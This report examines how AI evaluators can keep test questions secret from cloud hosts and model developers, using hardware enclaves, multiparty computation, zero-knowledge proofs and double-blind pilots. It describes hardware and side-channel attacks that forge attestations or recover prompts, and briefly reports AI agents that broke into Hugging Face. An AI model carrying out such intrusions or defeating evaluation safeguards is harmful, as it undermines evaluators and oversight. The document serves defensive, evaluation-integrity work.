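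Much of the legal trouble since then has concerned the contractors who did the work. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) reports at least seven class actions and lists screenshots of contractors' computers among the exposed material. Screenshots also matter for test secrecy, because one taken while a contractor writes a test question is another copy of that question, which the evaluator may not know exists.

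Any AI company that looked at the stolen files could have learned about other companies' tests. It would have learned little about its own, since the companies had ordered the rubrics themselves. A government evaluator has similar weak points if it hires outside experts through a supplier or relies on a shared tool for its calls to models. AISI's Connect layer handles such calls, and an attacker who got into a layer like that could see prompts for several developers' models at once.

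### Why a host's spying might stay hidden

None of these cases involved a cloud company spying on an evaluator. OpenAI had the FrontierMath problems by agreement, AISI found flaws in its own setup, and outsiders broke into Hugging Face and Mercor.

These cases lean towards exposures that somebody was in a position to notice, so they may make tied hosts look like a smaller worry than they are. A contractor could complain about FrontierMath because dozens of mathematicians had worked on it. Hugging Face caught the agents because the agents had to break in, and their attack left more than 17,000 recorded actions to study. A host that read a customer's files with its own administrative tools would trigger no intrusion alarm, and only a few employees might know.

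## How hardware enclaves hide data from the machine's owner

A cloud company can read a running test because it controls the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical computer into several virtual machines. On ordinary hardware, the hypervisor can read and change everything in a customer's memory. Background checks and access logs limit which employees can use this access, but Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) point out in *AMD SEV-SNP* that the hypervisor still has it. An enclave removes most of this access by encrypting the customer's memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives.

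AMD's version, SEV-SNP, and Intel's version, TDX, each protect a whole virtual machine. Intel's older product, SGX, protects individual programs. NVIDIA offers a confidential mode for graphics chips (GPUs), which do most of the computing for large language models.

### From the chip factory to the first question

Suppose an evaluator wants to grade a model's replies on a rented AMD machine without letting the host see the correct answers. The answers are on the host's disk in encrypted form, and only the evaluator has the key that opens them. The procedure goes like this:

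1. When AMD makes the processor, it burns secret numbers into the chip that no software can read. The chip derives a private signing key from these secrets and from the version of its firmware (its built-in software). AMD issues a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine AMD chip.
2. The host starts a virtual machine for the evaluator. A small separate processor on the chip creates a random memory key for that virtual machine alone. The chip encrypts everything on its way out to memory and decrypts it on the way back. When the virtual machine stops, the chip destroys the key.
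3. As the software loads, the chip measures it by computing a hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters the data.
4. The evaluator sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before. The software in the enclave asks the chip for a report and includes the nonce in the request, along with a hash of the public key for an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.
5. The chip signs a report of about one kilobyte with the measurement, the nonce, the firmware versions and some security settings. This is the attestation.
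6. The evaluator checks the signature against AMD's certificates, checks the nonce, and compares the measurement with the value it expected. It also rejects old firmware and any machine with debugging switched on.
7. If everything matches, the evaluator sends the key for the answers over the connection from step 4.

Without the nonce, the host could save a report from an honest machine and show it again after changing the software.

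The chip builds the measurement up one block of memory at a time:

new value = SHA-384(old value, hash of the block, address, type, permissions)

SHA-384 is a standard hash function. Since each hash feeds into the next, the final value changes if the host alters a byte, moves a block or loads the blocks in a different order. If the host added one line to the grading program to copy the answers, step 6 would fail and the answers would stay encrypted.

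The measurement covers only what loads at the start, typically the firmware, the core of the operating system and its start-up settings. It doesn't include a grading program that the machine downloads later. The evaluator has to build that program into the measured software, or have the measured software check it before running it.

The host can still switch the machine off, and it can see when the machine is busy and how much data goes in and out. In the earlier example with 400 questions, a working enclave would leave the host with little more than usage records, but each developer would still receive 300 prompts through its API. To hide those prompts, the evaluator would have to run the model inside the enclave as well, as Google's 2026 pilot did with a Gemini model.

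### Which software to trust

The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work properly for the data to stay secret. In an enclave, it includes the chip, its firmware, the operating system and the program that handles the data. Attestation shows which software loaded, but the chip will sign a report even if the program has a hidden back door.

Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that still allows remote logins. An administrator could wait until the evaluator had checked the attestation, then log in and change the code. They recommend using an operating system with remote login, keyboard and screen disabled, and programs that can send out very little data.

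The evaluator also needs to know what software the measurement stands for. The measurement alone shows only that the machine is running some fixed piece of software. If the build is reproducible, anyone who compiles the public source code gets a bit-for-bit identical file, and therefore the same measurement. The evaluator can then rebuild the software and compare measurements, or ask an auditor to do it, and one honest person who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.

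Nobody outside AMD or Intel can rebuild the lowest layers, because the companies keep that code closed. Trask and colleagues consider this tolerable, partly because every customer gets the same firmware and a host can't give one of them a different version. But the firmware can have bugs. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) describes a flaw in the Intel software that manages TDX enclaves. A hostile customer could have used it to extract that software's memory one bit at a time.

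This gives evaluators a reason to start with a short program that decrypts the answers, compares them with the model's replies and outputs a score. Such a program is far easier to inspect than an agent test. AISI's Inspect is open source, which makes rebuilding easier, but an agent test also needs target systems, tools and many other packages, any of which could contain a security flaw.

### What it costs in speed

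Such a grading program can run in an enclave on an ordinary processor, but a language model would be slow there. In *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026), a model with 8 billion parameters took about 11 seconds per request on a processor with TDX, compared with 0.4 seconds on an NVIDIA H20 in confidential mode. At 11 seconds each, 300 questions would take nearly an hour, and current frontier models are much larger.

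In confidential mode, an NVIDIA GPU encrypts its connections to the processor and to other GPUs. The evaluator checks the GPU's attestation together with the processor's. Measurements of how much confidential mode slows the GPU vary a lot. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) found almost no slowdown on an H100, an NVIDIA chip that many clouds still use. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) found a large slowdown on the same chip when models were repeatedly swapped in and out of its memory. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found a slowdown between these two on the same type of Google machine that the pilot used.

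The newest figures come from Asad and Grunseid's *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). They tested the more recent B200 on models with up to 397 billion parameters. Both work for Confidential.ai, which sells this technology, so they have an interest in reporting low figures, but they also published the unfavorable results.

| Chip and year of test | Work | Speed lost |
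|---|---|---|
| H100, 2024 | Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters | About 1% |
| H100, 2025 | Several models, swapped in and out of memory | 31–41% |
| H100, 2026 | Mistral-7B; Qwen3-30B | 15%; 17% |
| B200, 2026 | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), tuned software | 1.5–3% |
| B200, 2026 | One GPU, standard software | 35–39% |
| B200, 2026 | Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

The table gives the share of output lost. Wang and colleagues report larger percentages (17.7% and 21.1%) for the same measurements because they divide by the slower speed. Martínez Ibarra and colleagues also divide by the slower speed to get their figure of 45–70%.

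Asad and Grunseid explain the variation by saying that the encryption slows communication but hardly affects computing. Each command from the processor to the GPU took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode and 3.5 microseconds without it. In their simulation, a model needed about 181 commands for each step of writing its reply. Sending the commands one by one made the step 2.4 times as long, while recording them once and sending them as a set made it only 4% longer.

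An evaluator can tolerate these slowdowns. A run that keeps one H100 busy for seven days would take about eight and a half days at a 17% loss, and renting a second GPU would more than make up for that. An evaluator that compares a new model with several older ones should finish with each before loading the next. The slowdown for the largest models is less certain, because they may need several machines at once and Asad and Grunseid measured only one.

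### The assumption that two companies won't collude

An enclave still requires trust, but splits it between the company that runs the chip and the company that secures it, as Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes. According to Trask and colleagues, the host and the chip maker would have to collude to break the protection.

With AMD or Intel chips this assumption is fairly safe. Amazon might want to see a test of Claude, but AMD would have to help, for instance by issuing a certificate for a chip that didn't exist. AMD would gain little from one evaluation and would put its reputation with every cloud customer at risk. The assumption gets much weaker if the host takes over more of the work:

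| Arrangement | Runs the machine | Makes the protecting chips | Checks the attestation | Could break the secrecy, chip flaws aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD or Intel enclave, with the evaluator checking | Host | AMD or Intel | Evaluator | Host and chip maker together |
| Google's 2026 pilot | Google | Intel and NVIDIA | Google's services | Possibly Google alone |
| AWS Nitro | AWS | AWS | Customer, using AWS's evidence | AWS alone |

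In the second row, Intel and NVIDIA made the chips, but Google's services signed and verified the report that the participants relied on. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this requires trusting Google more. If the host both runs the machine and announces that it passed the check, the evaluator needs another way to confirm the result, such as demanding the chip maker's original signed report and verifying it independently.

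Google and Microsoft can both offer machines in which the chips protecting the data come from another company. Google's confidential H100 service requires an Intel TDX processor, and Rajore and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, ran their H100 tests on Azure. Both companies also design their own chips, and an enclave that depended on those would have the same weakness as Nitro, particularly for a test of Gemini on Google's hardware.

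AMD's attestation system has a smaller gap. It lets cloud companies sign attestations with a key that doesn't identify the individual chip, because some of them don't want customers to tell their machines apart. The signature still shows that the hardware is genuine, but the evaluator can't use a list of approved chips, which is one of the few defences against a stolen signing key.

### AWS Nitro and its outside review

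Nitro matters most for AISI, which built its research platform on AWS. Every new type of EC2 machine since the beginning of 2018 has been based on Nitro. Amazon designed Nitro's main parts, which are cards that control the machine and its input and output, a security chip that checks the firmware at start-up, and a small hypervisor.

AMD and Intel designed their enclaves assuming that the hypervisor is hostile, whereas in Nitro the hypervisor is part of the protection. AWS says that nobody can log in to the underlying computer or read a customer's memory, and that even the most senior operators can do maintenance only through a limited set of logged commands that don't give access to customer data. AWS counts this as confidential computing and includes it with every Nitro machine.

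Customers can also create Nitro Enclaves, isolated areas that share no memory or processor cores with the rest of the customer's machine and can produce an attestation. These could be very useful against the kind of flaw AISI found on its own platform, where one researcher's account could reach other researchers' data. They protect less against AWS itself, because the evidence in the attestation comes from AWS's hardware and firmware.

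In late 2022, AWS commissioned the British security firm NCC Group to review Nitro. The French edition of the review, *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), examines seven claims, including that staff can't log in to the hosts and that no administrative command can reach customer content. Redford and Kuan concluded that the design fully supports all seven. It has no emergency procedure for bypassing the controls and no way to install special software on one customer's machine. AWS's internal attack team also regularly tests whether the monitoring catches misuse.

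NCC relied mostly on interviews with senior Nitro engineers, along with AWS's documents and some screen sharing, and did no hands-on testing. Its review excluded the hypervisor's code, the cards, their firmware and the physical security of the data centres. Redford and Kuan say they can't vouch for the accuracy of what AWS told them, or confirm that AWS built the system as designed.

AWS's account is more favorable. In *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, Liguori writes that NCC "affirmed our claims". That is true of the design, but a customer could easily take it to mean that someone had tested the machines.

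Three points in the review are less reassuring for an evaluator than for an ordinary customer. The first is its reliance on incentives. NCC argued in April 2023 that AWS employees have no reason to want access to customers' data, but about five months later Amazon announced its first investment in Anthropic. Some people at Amazon might now be quite interested in an unpublished test of Claude.

According to the review, AWS also limits how many machines a malicious operator could affect, so that the damage would resemble a small hardware failure. A bank with thousands of machines can tolerate that, but an evaluator's test questions would all fit on one machine, so a single compromise could expose them all.

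NCC's review found that a rogue employee could not add unauthorised functions to the system. That finding does not cover functions authorised by Amazon's management. NCC explicitly gives no assurance about later policy changes, whether AWS chooses them or is forced to make them. AWS has put the controls against operator access into its Service Terms, so removing them would at least break a written promise. But an evaluator that wants a technical barrier against Amazon as a company needs an enclave whose keys and certificates come from someone else.

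### Cheap attacks on the memory

AMD and Intel enclaves keep their encryption keys inside the processor but store the encrypted data in separate memory modules. Since late 2024, researchers have published four attacks that exploit this with inexpensive equipment. All four require physical access to a machine.

| Attack | Products | Equipment | Result | Chip makers' reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | AMD SEV-SNP | About $10 | Broke the protection of enclave memory | A new firmware check at start-up |
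| Battering RAM (September 2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | Under €50 | Reached protected memory | Out of scope |
| WireTap (October 2025) | Intel SGX | Under $1,000 | Extracted an attestation key | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Extracted an Intel attestation key and secret keys from an AMD enclave | Out of scope |

The BadRAM attack used a memory module that gave the processor false information about the module's size, according to SecurityWeek's *BadRAM Attack Uses $10 Equipment to Break AMD Processor Protections*. AMD added a check for this at start-up, and the attestation now shows whether the chip completed it. Battering RAM, an attack developed partly by the same researchers, uses a small circuit board between the processor and the memory. It interferes only once the machine is running, so the start-up check doesn't catch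 it. KU Leuven, where some of the researchers work, says a data-centre maintenance worker or a government could carry out the attack without leaving a trace.

The WireTap and TEE.fail attacks record encrypted data passing between processor and memory. They work because the encryption is deterministic, meaning the same data at the same address always produces the same scrambled text. If a location only holds a few possible values, an observer can learn which scrambled text stands for which value. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers varied the encryption with every write, which prevented this kind of attack, as *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains. Intel gave that up on servers to increase protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

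The low cost of the attack equipment surprised people. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier estimate of $170,000, but they built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000. They used it to extract the attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date. The attack also needs control of the machine's operating system, but it takes three minutes, according to Schneier on Security. WireTap took up to 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

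A stolen attestation key is more useful to an attacker than the contents of one enclave, because whoever has it can "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware", as the WireTap researchers told The Hacker News (2025), while running the customer's program without protection. Chuang and colleagues did this with TDX. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, so that an unprotected language-model service passed the checks. An evaluator deceived in this way would see a valid signature, a fresh nonce and the right measurement, and would then send its questions to a machine that the host could read.

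AMD's start-up check dealt with BadRAM, but in their replies to the three later attacks, Intel and AMD promise no fix for machines already in use. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel confirms that the attack works on its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and on Xeon 6, and repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigation, for the same reason. It had given the same answer to Battering RAM. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them an update can't change how existing chips encrypt memory.

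### When the suspect owns the building

The chip makers' position is reasonable for most customers. A bank that rents a machine from Amazon worries about hackers and other tenants, and Amazon's guards and cameras keep both away from the hardware. *TEE Anchor* says that machines in tightly guarded data centres resist these attacks better.

For a test of a model that the host has a stake in, the guards work for the suspect. Asad and colleagues describe the contradiction plainly. SEV-SNP assumes that the company operating the hypervisor is hostile, and trusts the company that physically holds the machine not to tamper with it. In a public cloud, these are normally the same company. Chuang and colleagues draw the obvious conclusion: "Users of TEEs must ensure they trust their cloud." (TEE, for trusted execution environment, is another name for an enclave.)

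After TEE.fail, several blockchain projects started to check that an enclave's hardware is inside a recognised cloud provider's data centre. This protects them against unknown operators running their own servers, but it doesn't help an evaluator that distrusts the cloud provider itself. A list of approved chips is more useful if the evaluator, or someone it trusts, has inspected the machines containing them and can tell whether anyone has opened those machines since. AWS also installs Nitro hardware on customers' own premises, which would address the risk from physical access but leave Amazon in control of the firmware.

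A host could extract a key from another machine of the same type in its own laboratory, taking as much time as it liked, and then secretly run the evaluator's software on unprotected hardware. Because the host wouldn't need to touch the machine that runs the evaluator's enclave, a camera pointed at the evaluator's rack would record nothing unusual.

### What the host can learn through software

A host may not need to open the machine to learn what an enclave is processing. *TDXRay* (2026) describes how a host can work out the prompts sent to a language model inside a TDX enclave by watching which parts of memory the enclave uses. Before a model reads a prompt, a program called a tokenizer looks up each piece of the text in a table. The table's contents are encrypted, but the pattern of lookups reveals the words. One recording is enough, and the reconstructed prompts were more than 90% similar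 to the originals across several families of models, according to *OTRO* (2026).

This matters a lot for an evaluator that uses a language model as a grader, because everything the grader reads, including the rubric, passes through the tokenizer. An ordinary program that checks for a flag has no tokenizer, though other programs can also leak data through their memory patterns. The researchers who discovered the attack suggest disguising the lookups in the short term, and think Intel will have to improve the hardware in the long run.

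*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows how to use software alone to extract the root secret behind the attestation key of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. An attacker with that secret can forge attestations for any firmware version, so requiring the latest version is no protection. Asad and colleagues say that a patch exists for the first flaw in the attack chain. An evaluator can also refuse Milan machines, because AMD issues separate certificates for each processor family.

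Side channels such as the one in *TDXRay* are outside AMD's guarantees as well. The evaluator can't tell from a valid attestation how much its memory use and timing reveal.

### What the host would have to do

All the attacks described here are demonstrations by researchers. A cloud company could easily afford the equipment and already employs people with the skills, though organising them would be harder.

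To use a stolen attestation key, somebody has to attack a machine and extract the key, and somebody has to change the systems that decide where the evaluator's software runs. The results then have to reach a person who works on the model or advises its developer. A few people could do all this, but they would probably come from different departments, and any of them could refuse or report it. AWS says it strictly controls physical access to its data centres, and its internal systems keep logs. The logs belong to the host, but altering them would involve still more people.

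An enclave would also take away the host's excuses for reading the data. If an employee opens an unencrypted file, the company can call it a mistake or blame a support procedure. Forging an attestation has to be deliberate, so it would be damaging evidence of intent in a lawsuit or criminal investigation.

In return, the host would gain only material that the developer doesn't already receive through its API. The company therefore seems unlikely to attack a properly checked AMD or Intel enclave, and a single employee seems very unlikely to. The software attacks seem somewhat more likely, because *TDXRay* needs no visit to the data centre and a few engineers who control the hypervisor could try it with much less help. Most of these attacks would leave the evaluator no evidence, so it couldn't confirm afterwards that its trust had been justified.

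The evaluator can limit the damage from a break-in by sending the 300 questions in six batches of 50, each after a new attestation, and deleting each batch before sending the next. The 100 reserve questions and the draft findings don't need to be on the machine. A host that broke in for one afternoon would get 50 questions, and would have to keep the attack going for the whole test to get the rest.

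## Prototypes and pilots of tests that neither side can see

An enclave hides an evaluator's files from the host, but the developer's model still has to read the questions, and whoever runs the model can usually read them too. A double-blind evaluation has to keep the questions from the developer and the weights from the evaluator. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), a position paper, argues that existing methods of outside testing protect this mutual privacy poorly and neglect the evaluator's side in particular. Since 2024, several groups have built systems that try to do better, some with enclaves and some with cryptography whose security doesn't depend on a chip.

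### TRUCE, and calculating on data that nobody sees whole

In 2024, Rajore and colleagues built TRUCE, an open-source platform for private tests. In three of its five arrangements, the participants have to trust the developer, who receives the questions through its API; the test's owner, who downloads an open model; or a third party, who receives both the model and the test. A fourth uses an enclave. The developer and the evaluator encrypt their material with the enclave's public key, and the enclave decrypts it, runs the test and releases the result. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a similar prototype for safety tests, which also lets users check later that they are talking to a model that passed.

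TRUCE's remaining option, secure multiparty computation, needs no special chip. The two sides calculate the model's answer together, and neither ever holds the other's data in readable form. They split each number into random-looking pieces. Suppose the evaluator wants to hide the number 7, and all arithmetic wraps round at 100. It picks a random number, say 52, keeps that, and sends the developer 55. Together the pieces make 107, which wraps round to 7, but 55 alone could be a piece of any number.

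Adding two hidden numbers is easy, because each side adds its own pieces. Multiplying them takes messages. In a textbook method, a dealer gives both sides pieces of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product. To multiply x and y, the two sides reveal only x − a and y − b to each other, and then use

xy = ab + (x − a)b + (y − b)a + (x − a)(y − b)

The two differences look random, and each side can compute its own piece of the right-hand side. TRUCE uses a more efficient scheme, but its two machines still have to exchange data for every question, and a language model does billions of multiplications for each token.

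Rajore and colleagues measured the cost with two machines on Microsoft's cloud, each with an H100 GPU:

| Model and test | Questions | Ordinary run, seconds per question | Enclave | Multiparty | Data exchanged in the multiparty run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base on SST2 | 1,821 | 0.0014 | 0.0016 | 1.3 | 1.4 terabytes |
| Airavata on IndicXNLI | 5,010 | 0.0083 | 0.0085 | 12.2 | 76 terabytes |
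| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) on Lambada | 5,153 | 0.0530 | 0.0535 | 12.3 | 199 terabytes |

For Llama 2, the joint calculation took about 230 times as long as an ordinary run. The whole Lambada test would take 17.5 hours instead of less than five minutes, which an evaluator could tolerate. The traffic is a bigger problem. Each question requires 39 gigabytes, even though the model only has to predict the last word of a passage. A longer reply would need more passes through the model, and so more traffic.

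*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (2026) projects published measurements of such systems to models with 70 billion parameters. The projected traffic is 18 to 58 gigabytes per token. On the 24-gigabit-per-second link that Rajore and colleagues used, the traffic alone would take 6 to 19 seconds per token, which comes to between 50 minutes and 2 hours 40 minutes for a 500-token reply and 10 to 34 days for 300 such replies. Schemes of the type TRUCE uses would also need about 1.4 terabytes of keys from a dealer. Homomorphic encryption, which lets one side compute on data without decrypting it, avoids the constant messages but would take about 7.6 minutes per token, and only if it handled 32 queries together. These figures are extrapolated from much smaller models and could be far off, but the projected slowdown is between a thousand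 and a hundred thousand times, compared with an ordinary run that takes tens of milliseconds per token.

Multiparty computation might therefore suit a multiple-choice test of a mid-sized model, but it has conditions that an evaluator could easily miss. TRUCE's version assumes that both sides run the agreed program faithfully, and the developer has to reveal the model's architecture (how its layers fit together), though not its weights. The two machines also need different hosts, because a company that can read the memory of both can put the pieces back together. Rajore and colleagues ran both on Azure, which is fine for measuring speed, but an evaluator worried about a host tied to the developer would have to keep its half somewhere else.

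Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find bad questions, as the 42% error rate in FrontierMath's hardest tier showed. Rajore and colleagues propose a spot check. The evaluator first publishes a cryptographic commitment to each question, which keeps the question hidden but stops the evaluator from changing it later. An auditor picks 100 questions at random and the evaluator reveals them. If fewer than 95% of the questions were sound, the chance that all 100 would pass is at most 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. For a test as faulty as FrontierMath's hardest tier, a sample of ten questions would include at least one bad one 99.6% of the time, though the auditor would still have to recognise the mistake. An enclave can then check that the test it runs matches the commitments, so the evaluator can't show the auditor a good test and use another.

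### Proving a score without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, used such proofs to show that a hidden model really achieved its published score. The procedure has four steps:

1. The developer publishes a hash of the model's weights.
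2. It runs the model on the test and records each reply.
3. For each reply, it generates a proof that a model with that hash turns this question into that answer.
4. Anyone can check the proofs, which is quick and doesn't require the weights.

This prevents a developer from inventing a score. It does much less to keep a test secret, because the developer generates the proofs and needs the questions in readable form to do so. South and colleagues discuss private benchmarks, where the published proof includes only a hash of the test in place of the questions and answers. This hides the test from the public, but the developer still sees all of it.

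A valid proof also doesn't show how the model came by its answers, so a model that had memorised the whole test would still produce valid proofs. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) tries to fill this gap with proofs about training, for models with up to 13 billion parameters. For the largest, committing to the weights takes about half an hour, and proving one 512-token challenge takes 130.6 seconds. To show that a test was absent from its training data, a developer would have to account for trillions of tokens, which is far beyond what such proofs can currently handle.

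The score also doesn't show which model customers get. South and colleagues suggest that a customer could challenge the provider to prove that a given reply came from the model with the published hash. Random challenges would make it risky for the provider to secretly swap models, but each challenge checks only one reply.

Until recently, these proofs took too much computation to be practical for large models. South and colleagues needed 46 minutes and a 219-gigabyte key to prove a single token from a model with 250,000 parameters. For Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, *DiFR* (2025) gives a time of 803 seconds per pass with a system called zkLLM, and repeats an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer would take 18 days.

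That estimate looks far too high. It multiplies 803 seconds by 2,000, as if one pass covered one token. But *Sable* (2026) puts zkLLM's cost at 30.2 picoseconds per parameter and token, and that only comes to about 803 seconds if the pass covered roughly 2,000 tokens:

30.2 × 10⁻¹² s × 13 × 10⁹ parameters × 2,048 tokens ≈ 804 s

Every token in a finished reply is known, so a single pass can cover them all, and the proof should take about 13 minutes. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for zkLLM on the smaller, 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which fits this interpretation.

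Proving time has also fallen a lot since then. *Sable* reports 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds per parameter and token on a model with 32 billion parameters, 40 to 64 times less than zkLLM, partly because of a faster GPU. At that rate, a 2,000-token reply would take 31 to 48 seconds to prove, and 300 replies would take between two and a half and four hours. *Sable*'s proofs don't yet hide the weights. A rival system, FlashProve, hides them and is about as fast, at 0.56 picoseconds for each parameter the model uses on a token. *Towards Verifiable AI* describes a faster method that commits to a whole run in 5.8 milliseconds and lets a customer check a sample of it. But this method relies on weaker assumptions than cryptography, and each check reveals some of the weights.

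These proofs are becoming practical to run, but they don't keep an evaluator's questions secret from the developer. Enclaves are still the only method anyone has tried on a commercial model.

### The 2024 trial

OpenMined, a non-profit that writes open-source privacy software, tried the enclave method with AISI and Anthropic in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes this as the first practical test of NVIDIA's H100 enclaves for an AI evaluation between two organisations. Both the model and the questions were public. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a set of biology questions, stood in for AISI's questions.

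AISI and Anthropic each ran a server with OpenMined's program PySyft, which holds an organisation's private material and controls what others may do with it. The enclave ran on Microsoft Azure, so the host and the developer were different companies. A researcher wrote the test program using mock versions of the model and the questions, which had the right format but invented contents. Both organisations then read the program and signed it. The enclave fetched the model and the questions over encrypted connections, ran the program, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

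The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the other 27 minutes agreeing on what to run, and OpenMined concluded that future work should focus on shortening that step. Participants also found the technical detail hard to follow, and asked for something as simple as the padlock that browsers show for a secure website.

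The trial showed that two organisations could complete the procedure. It couldn't show much about security, because the five questions were already public and nobody had a reason to steal them. The researcher could also see GPT-2's architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide.

### The 2026 pilot

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced tests in which both sides had something to keep secret. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes them as the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights were secret. "Frontier-class" is a generous description, because the model was small and came from a generation that Google had already replaced.

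Two outside bodies tested the model. The first was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which its founder, Brundage, describes in *The Launch of AVERI* as a think tank that is more action-oriented than usual. AVERI aims mainly to make independent audits of frontier AI companies possible, rather than to do the audits itself. It tested the model with prompts from AILuminate, a safety test made by the benchmarking consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the same model with its own prompts, which try to elicit harmful content in ways relevant to Singapore.

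The AILuminate prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. They covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The suppliers who wrote them had signed confidentiality agreements, and MLCommons had not shared the prompts widely, even with the working groups that designed the test.

Trask and colleagues, in their technical report on the pilot, describe the general procedure:

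1. The developer prepares its weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares its prompts and test code.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off but gets no other special powers.
3. Each side asks the enclave for a signed report of its software.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, the two sides exchange mock versions, as in 2024.
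5. Each side uploads its code and its private material.
6. Each side reads the other's code and decides whether to approve it. Nothing runs until both have approved.
7. The enclave runs the test and releases the result to whoever the two sides have chosen.

Step 6 is awkward when the code is a trade secret. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code, provided that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list. A function that adds two arrays of numbers can go on the list, because it can't send data anywhere. Hidden code that uses only such functions can't send out the evaluator's prompts. A program called syft-restrict checks the redacted code against the list.

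In the pilot, Google's software ran Gemini in Google's own cloud, on one H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, attached to a processor with Intel's TDX protection. The weights went into the enclave over an encrypted connection. AVERI encrypted the prompts before they went in and decrypted the model's replies when they came out. AVERI's staff graded the replies, so the grading rules stayed out of the enclave and no second language model had to read them. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or replies.

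Because Google could not see the replies, it got no early hint of what AVERI might conclude and no list of successful attacks to patch, unlike in a test through the API. The design therefore protects AVERI's questions and, for a while, its findings.

The technical report omits the number of prompts and the model's scores. It takes its slowdown figure of less than 5% from a 2023 NVIDIA article and reports no measurement of its own. Everyone who signed the report works for an organisation that took part, and OpenMined, which makes PySyft, lists Google among its early funders. The people describing the system therefore had reasons to want it to succeed, though none of this suggests that their description is wrong.

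A similar scheme is in use in medicine. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* that MLCommons now runs its medical testing platform on Google's confidential machines, so that hospitals can test AI models without exposing patients' data or the models' code.

### What Google could still have done

Isaac and colleagues write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". That claim is hard to establish for the pilot, because Google built the model, owned the machine and ran the services that signed and verified the attestation. Trask and colleagues admit three weaknesses, each of which might let Google see the prompts.

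The first is that Google runs Gemini with proprietary software, and rewriting it with only open-source parts was too much engineering for this project. AVERI therefore couldn't inspect all of the code that handled its prompts, and the approved-list check couldn't cover the proprietary code. AVERI knowingly accepted this limitation. But an enclave protects whatever program is inside it, including one that sends a copy of every prompt to another Google server. A prompt could also leak by accident, for example if an ordinary error-reporting tool attached the failed request to its report.

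Google could close this gap by finishing the rewrite, or by letting an engineer whom AVERI trusts read the code under a confidentiality agreement. It might take less work to run the closed code in a compartment with no network access and let data in or out only through a short, open program. AVERI would then need to inspect only that program and the mechanism that isolates the compartment. The pilot already reached Gemini through a Unix domain socket, a channel between programs on the same machine, which should make such a compartment easier to build. Trask and colleagues don't say whether anything stopped Google's software from opening other connections.

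Even confined code could signal to the host by delaying its replies. At one bit per reply, 300 replies would carry 38 bytes, less than one short question. Finer differences in delay would carry more data, so the open program should release replies at fixed intervals.

The second weakness is in Confidential Space, the operating system inside the enclave. Google publishes its source code and the measurements that users should expect, and outsiders have validated its build process. But nobody outside Google can rebuild a given version and get the same file, because each build requires Google's private signing keys. Google could compile a version with a back door and publish its measurement as the correct one, and AVERI's comparison would still find a match. If Google built the system first and added the signature afterwards, outsiders could rebuild and compare everything except the signature.

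A gap of this kind can easily go unnoticed. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes an audit of an enclave system at Meta, WhatsApp's owner. The firm found 28 problems, eight of which could have let an attacker get around the privacy guarantees. In one case, the system read some configuration files after taking its measurement, so a malicious insider at Meta could have added a line that loaded hidden code without changing the measurement. Trail of Bits also explains how the problems were fixed. Finding such problems takes specialists with access to the code, and nobody on AVERI's side had full access in the pilot.

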